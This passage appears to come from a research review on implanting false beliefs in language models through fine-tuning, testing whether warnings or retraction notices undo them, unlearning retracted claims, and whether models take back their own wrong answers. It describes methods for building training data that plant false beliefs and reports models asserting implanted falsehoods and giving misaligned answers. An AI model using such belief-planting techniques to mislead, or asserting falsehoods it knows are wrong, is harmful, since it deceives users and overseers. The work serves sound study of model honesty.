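A more basic problem is that using the warning may not reduce the loss. If every document about the race has a warning and then describes Sheeran winning, a model predicts the text equally well whether it treats the victory as fact or fiction, so knowing that the claim is false saves zero bits in the terms of the earlier calculations. The loss therefore doesn't favour treating the victory as fiction, which is what the experimenter wants.

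Suppose instead that 10% of the documents have no warning and name the real winner. A model that had learned both names but didn't use the warnings would do best by giving Sheeran a probability of 90% and the real winner 10%. Its loss would average h(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits each time it predicted the name. A model that used the warnings could avoid this loss, and would also learn to name the real winner when there was no warning, as in an ordinary question.

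Reliability tags may have worked when warnings didn't because learning what the random tags meant helped the model predict the answered questions in its training data. The warnings in *Believe It or Not* and Penman's experiments had no such connection to the rest of the training text.

Penman's comparison method supports this explanation. It trains a model on documents without warnings, and also trains it to match the answers the original model gives when its prompt identifies the content as fictional, so the loss directly rewards treating the claim as false. With this method, the model resisted the Sheeran claim in 95% of answers and the dentist claim in 100%. Its weights could therefore store both the story and the fact that it was fictional when the loss rewarded doing so. The method needs new questions and answers for every subject, whereas Goggles need training only once for a given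 model and purpose.

#### Why pretending is different

The effect of the instruction to pretend is harder to explain, because here too the loss doesn't reward the model for remembering that the story is false. *Believe It or Not* suggests that the instruction leads the model to adopt a role, so that training changes how it plays the role but not its ordinary answers. Unlike a plain warning, an instruction to pretend gives a reason for the false text that follows.

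A simpler possible explanation is that the model could predict many of the answers by copying from the false story in the system prompt. If its loss was already low, training would have changed the weights very little. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the same kind of instruction worked less well in documents that also began with a summary of the story. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give the model the full story with a plain warning and no instruction to pretend. If the model still didn't treat the story as true after training, copying would be the more likely explanation.

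The instruction probably has to be present during training. Before training, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed their instruction to assert a false outcome. The resulting models asserted that outcome on new questions, even where they still represented the true one internally.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the more strongly a model still represented an event's true outcome, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 across the events they tested, excluding one exception. A warning that changed a model's internal representation without changing its answers might therefore be worse than one that did nothing. The correlation doesn't prove this, and the study didn't test warnings.

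### Retracting a belief after implanting it

In these experiments, the warning arrived together with the claim, before the model had formed a belief. A retraction usually comes later. To study this, an experimenter could implant a belief, confirm it with the tests described earlier, and then continue training on retractions. Belief might weaken for reasons unrelated to the retractions, so the experiment would need several versions of this later training:

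- Ordinary web text would show how much the belief fades during any further training.
- The original documents with warnings added would show whether a denial can outweigh another repetition of the claim. The results so far suggest that it usually can't.
- Short notices that deny the claim without retelling the story would make the denial a much larger share of the text.
- Documents that take the true answer for granted and never mention the claim would show whether new information alone is enough to replace the belief. If they worked as well as the notices, the model might not need to understand the denials at all.

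The number of retractions also matters. A model trained on 10,000 documents supporting a claim might not change its answer after training on 100 retraction notices, however well it can interpret them. The experimenter should therefore vary the number of notices and compare each result with the effect of training on the same number of tokens from documents that give the true answer. The best subject would be an event that occurred after the model's original training data, because the model would not have already learned an answer about it.

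### False warnings on true claims

Even if warnings kept a model from believing any false claim, that wouldn't show that the model tracks the truth. The warnings in the experiments by Penman and in *Believe It or Not* were always right, so a model that obeyed every warning would have given the correct answers. To test whether a model tracks the truth or only obeys warnings, an experimenter has to put the same warnings on documents whose claims are true.

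| What the model does | False claim, no warning | False claim, warning | True claim, no warning | True claim, false warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores warnings and believes the documents | Believes it | Believes it | Believes it | Believes it |
| Obeys warnings | Believes it | Rejects it | Believes it | Rejects it |
| Tracks the truth | Rejects it | Rejects it | Believes it | Believes it |

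The last column is misleading by itself because a model that ignores warnings keeps the true claim, just as a truth-tracking model does. The evidence so far suggests that most models would ignore the warning. Keeping a true claim despite a false warning is therefore evidence that a model tracks truth only if the same model also rejects false claims.

In *Believe It or Not*, warnings weakened belief only when the claim conflicted with something the model already knew well. If that knowledge also kept the model believing familiar truths despite warnings that they were false, the model would appear to track the truth when it was only returning to the answers it gave before fine-tuning.

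Invented claims avoid this problem, provided that separate documents contain evidence about which ones are true. Penman's brief rounds of fine-tuning used only a paragraph and five paraphrases for each subject, so an experiment with hundreds of claims should be practical. It could use 200 true claims and 200 false ones, with warnings on 140 of the false claims and 20 of the true ones. A claim with a warning would be false 87.5% of the time. Obeying the warnings would usually give the right answer, but it would give the wrong one for all 20 true claims that have warnings. A truth-tracking model would use the separate evidence to accept those 20 claims and reject the 60 false claims that have no warning.

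This test is informative only if the model first learns to use warnings as evidence about whether claims are true. The experimenter could add answered questions about other claims, so that the warnings help to predict the answers, as the reliability tags did. The warnings about those claims should have the same 12.5% error rate, because training on warnings that were always right would encourage the model to trust them completely.

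Another version of the test would use goggles on documents about real people the model had never encountered. Penman used them only on false content. If goggles just add "this is fictional" to whatever the model learns, its answers should describe the real people as fictional as often as the invented ones. Penman found a small effect of this kind on true facts related to the invented subjects. After training with the Redwood explanation, the model's answers about those facts changed by 0.033 on Penman's measure, compared with 0.003 after ordinary fine-tuning. The whole change was in questions about whether something was real.

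If the training data included independent evidence about the real people, Goggles might instead label them fictional less often than the invented ones. Goggles use the model's activations, which may partly indicate whether a statement fits what the model has learned elsewhere. The experimenter would then need to remove that evidence and repeat the test to check that the difference came from the evidence and not from the style of the documents.

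## Retracted papers and self-correction in existing models

Existing models have been trained on many real claims, some of which were later retracted. Researchers can ask these models about retractions without building a corpus or implanting a belief. But researchers usually don't know which documents were in a model's training data, or how often each appeared.

### Recognising famous retracted papers

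In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models that anyone can download: GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. The models ran offline, so they couldn't look anything up. The test used 161 retracted articles that had drawn a lot of attention online, since a model is most likely to have learned about those retractions. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. For each article, Thelwall gave the models the title and abstract, asked whether the article had been retracted, and requested the reason and the text of the retraction notice.

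GPT OSS identified 29 of the 161 papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%). The models' detailed explanations were usually wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but the journal's notice cited misreported materials, measurements and data processing.

Thelwall also tested 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted, and false alarms were rare. The models wrongly called an article retracted 28 times when given the title and abstract, and 55 times when given the full text, although almost half of the full-text runs produced no usable answer. The models had therefore learned something related to retraction. All three also identified the same 14 articles as retracted, when fewer than one would be expected if their answers were independent.

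But the models may have learned only which kinds of paper tend to be retracted. The retracted articles were famous, while the comparison articles were ordinary ones from eight journals of one publisher. A model could get similar results by guessing that sensational abstracts came from retracted papers, and the invented explanations would be consistent with that guess. Equally famous articles that have not been retracted would make a better comparison.

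The prompt may also have lowered the scores. It required answers based on the title and abstract, and the models often replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction. They could usually find a marker when there was one. Three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" in their titles had been included in the comparison set by mistake, and the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine full-text runs. A different question might reveal more of what the models had learned in training.

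The models probably weren't inferring retractions from flaws in the research, because they reported flaws in too many articles to single out the few that journals retract. When Thelwall asked them about clear errors in the articles' methods, Gemma reported some in at least 97% of each journal's articles, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal.

### Disbelieving the finding

A model may treat a finding as false because later studies contradict it, even if it can't identify the original paper as retracted. It may also identify a paper as retracted and still be right to treat the finding as true, because journals retract papers for reasons such as plagiarism and duplicate publication, which don't make a finding false. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia counted the reasons given in notices for about 12,650 retracted papers. The notices cited errors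 or unreliable results in 27% of cases, plagiarism in 11%, duplicate publication in 10%, and falsified or fabricated data in 7%.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, also tested whether ChatGPT 4o-mini would affirm claims from retracted articles. They first asked it to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They then took 61 claims from retracted articles, excluding articles retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. It answered yes, or mostly yes, two-thirds of the time, including for at least one claim that researchers had disproved more than a decade earlier.

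The two-thirds figure isn't a failure rate, because some of the claims may be true and some of the retractions may have come after the model's training data ended. To test whether the retractions affected the model's beliefs, an experimenter would have to ask it about similar claims from papers that haven't been retracted. If the model also accepted two-thirds of those claims, the retractions probably made no difference.

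Papers retracted for plagiarism could help to show whether a model tracks truth or only responds to retraction notices. A model that only responds to the notices should lower the probability of findings equally whether the paper was retracted for plagiarism or for errors, while one that tracks truth should do so mainly for the erroneous findings. The experimenter would have to allow for how often each finding appears in the training data, because a plagiarised finding also appears in the original paper.

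### Counting claims and retractions in open corpora

These studies can't show why a model's answer doesn't reflect a retraction. The training text might not have included the notice, or might have included it only once among hundreds of documents repeating the finding. The model might also have learned about the retraction in a form that prompting with the article's title doesn't elicit. All of these would produce the same answer, and researchers can begin to distinguish them only for models whose training text is public.

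Gracia searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers in the public training corpus Dolma, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and found about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in peS2o mentioned the retraction. If a model learned about such a paper only from peS2o, it was trained on the claim but not the retraction, so we can't tell how it treats retractions from the fact that it still believes the claim.

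The count has several weaknesses. Web pages elsewhere in Dolma may mention some of the retractions, and an AI model made all the judgements. The method for matching papers also failed its first accuracy check, though a larger check found 145 of 150 matches correct.

Later papers may also reinforce a retracted claim. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53% were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Of the 24 such citations that Gracia confirmed, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

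Knowing what a model was trained on isn't enough to tell what it learned. Gracia compared a language model trained on legal texts, including many uncorrected EU laws, with the general model it was built from. The legal model should have favoured the erroneous passages more often, but it favoured them in only 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model.

A label in the prompt had a much clearer effect. Gracia showed five other models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages. Without labels, they chose the correction 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose the correction at least 99% of the time. But the labels were always right, so the test doesn't show whether the models would reject a wrong one.

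Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, counted documents on both sides of 12 disputed medical claims. They searched three public corpora for documents in which two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared close together. GPT-4o then judged whether a sample of these documents supported or opposed the claim. These are their estimates for four of the claims in Dolma:

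| Disputed claim | Supporting documents | Share of documents taking a side that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 | 4% |
| Fluoridated water increases cancer risk | 5,000 | 61% |
| Magnet therapy is effective for arthritis | 330 | 66% |

Jia and colleagues then questioned models trained on these corpora. Across the claims, a model's tendency to support a claim correlated at 0.28 with the share of documents supporting it and at −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. With only 12 claims, neither figure can be distinguished from chance. A stronger correlation with the share would suggest that denials matter as well as repetition, but a model that follows the majority could also produce it.

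Claims that most documents get wrong are more informative. In all three corpora, more documents supported the claims about fluoride and magnet therapy than opposed them, and none of the three models trained on those corpora rejected either claim. This is consistent with models learning the majority view, though two claims are very little evidence. Real corpora also contain documents that deny true claims. Of the Dolma documents that took a side on whether the measles vaccine is safe and effective, 17% opposed the claim.

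The answers also depended on how Jia and colleagues worded the question. Four general models supported the disputed claims in 10% of answers when asked whether any evidence existed, and in 31% when the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How do vaccines contain microchips?"

### Attempts to remove retracted claims

If a journal retracts a paper after a model has learned its findings, the developer might try to remove those findings from the model. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove particular information from a model while preserving the rest. They tested it on 141 claims from 91 papers in the Dolma corpus that journals retracted after 2024, probably too late for the corpus to include the retraction notices. They also tested it on claims from computer science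 and medical papers.

Paul and colleagues generated several questions about each claim and split them into two sets. They trained a model to stop giving the original answers to the first set, then tested it on both. If the training had removed the claim itself, scores on both sets should have fallen. The table shows the results for the retracted papers after this training. *Gradient difference* lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while training on other answers the model should keep. *Preference optimisation* makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model, and in this study it was also combined with training on answers to keep.

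| Model and method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions about the same claims | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before unlearning | 88% | 85% | 59% |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 45% | 78% | 59% |
| OLMo, preference optimisation | 63% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B, before unlearning | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| Llama, gradient difference | 68% | 75% | 65% |
| Llama, preference optimisation | 33% | 13% | 51% |

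*(In the first two columns of results, an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the answer based on the retracted paper.)*

The scores before unlearning don't show how often models believe retracted claims, because Paul and colleagues used OLMo's own answers to select the questions.

They conclude that current methods mostly suppress answers to particular questions and leave the underlying claim in place. Gradient difference, for example, lowered OLMo's score by 43 points on the questions used in unlearning but by only 6 on the others. For claims from computer science, the drops were 36 points and 1 point.

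Other runs fit this pattern less well. When Paul and colleagues used the second set of questions to make OLMo unlearn the retracted claims, its score on the first set also fell, from 88% to 55%. Preference optimisation sharply reduced Llama's scores on both sets, but it also lowered the model's general knowledge test score by 14 points.

Llama scored 13%, lower than we would expect from guessing, since many questions offered only two options. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer or avoided the original one. A model that changes its answer from "true" to "false" after this kind of training may have learned only to contradict a sentence.

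Successful unlearning would also differ from learning about a retraction, because a model that had completely forgotten a claim couldn't warn a user that a journal had withdrawn it. In contrast, models fine-tuned on documents with disclaimers usually learned the claim but not the disclaimer.

### Models that take back their own answers

Researchers have more control when they study a model's own mistakes, because they can check separately whether the model has the information to recognise them. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, where "retraction" means taking back one's own answer, Yang and Jia did this in three steps:

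1. They asked a model a question that often produces errors, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton.
2. In a separate exchange, they asked the model where Clinton was born. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's reply contradicted it.
3. They repeated the original question, gave the model its wrong answer as the start of its response, and let it continue.

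The models rarely retracted their wrong answers, even though they had the information to do so. On questions about people's professions and birthplaces, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5 7B 11%. On questions asking for a celebrity's name given a parent's, the rates were 15%, 1.5% and 3%, respectively. When the models did retract an answer, it was wrong in 77% to 99% of cases. None had received the training on corrected mistakes used in the maths experiments.

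Yang and Jia then fitted a truth probe to right and wrong answers from unrelated question sets and applied it to each model's activations just after the model's own answer. The probe was poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. A model could give Clinton's correct birthplace when asked directly, yet represent her as a correct answer while responding to the original question. Yang and Jia call this representation the model's momentary belief.

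To test whether this belief affects retraction, they used the same kind of intervention as Ravfogel and colleagues, shifting the activations at the last token of an answer along the average difference between right and wrong answers. Shifting them towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, while shifting them towards "right" reduced retractions almost to zero. The question and answer stayed the same, so the change in activations must have caused the change in behaviour.

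The shift towards "wrong" also made models retract correct answers. In one version of the test, Llama retracted 97% of its wrong answers, but only about half of its retractions were of wrong answers, so it retracted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. A model's retractions therefore follow its momentary belief even when that belief is false.

The 70% figure doesn't show how strongly belief affects retraction in ordinary use, because Yang and Jia searched for settings that would produce retractions in natural language. Factors other than belief also affect retraction. On the birthplace questions, Llama ended its response immediately after the answer 74% of the time, which left no opportunity to retract it. Adding the word "is" after the answer forced it to continue, which alone raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57%. The same change made almost no difference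 on the celebrity questions.

Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to say after each answer whether it was correct. On new questions about professions and birthplaces, the model rejected 85% of its wrong answers, and 78% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The original probe also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that training made the model's momentary beliefs more accurate. But all the training labels were meant to be correct, so it is unclear whether those beliefs follow the facts or the labels.
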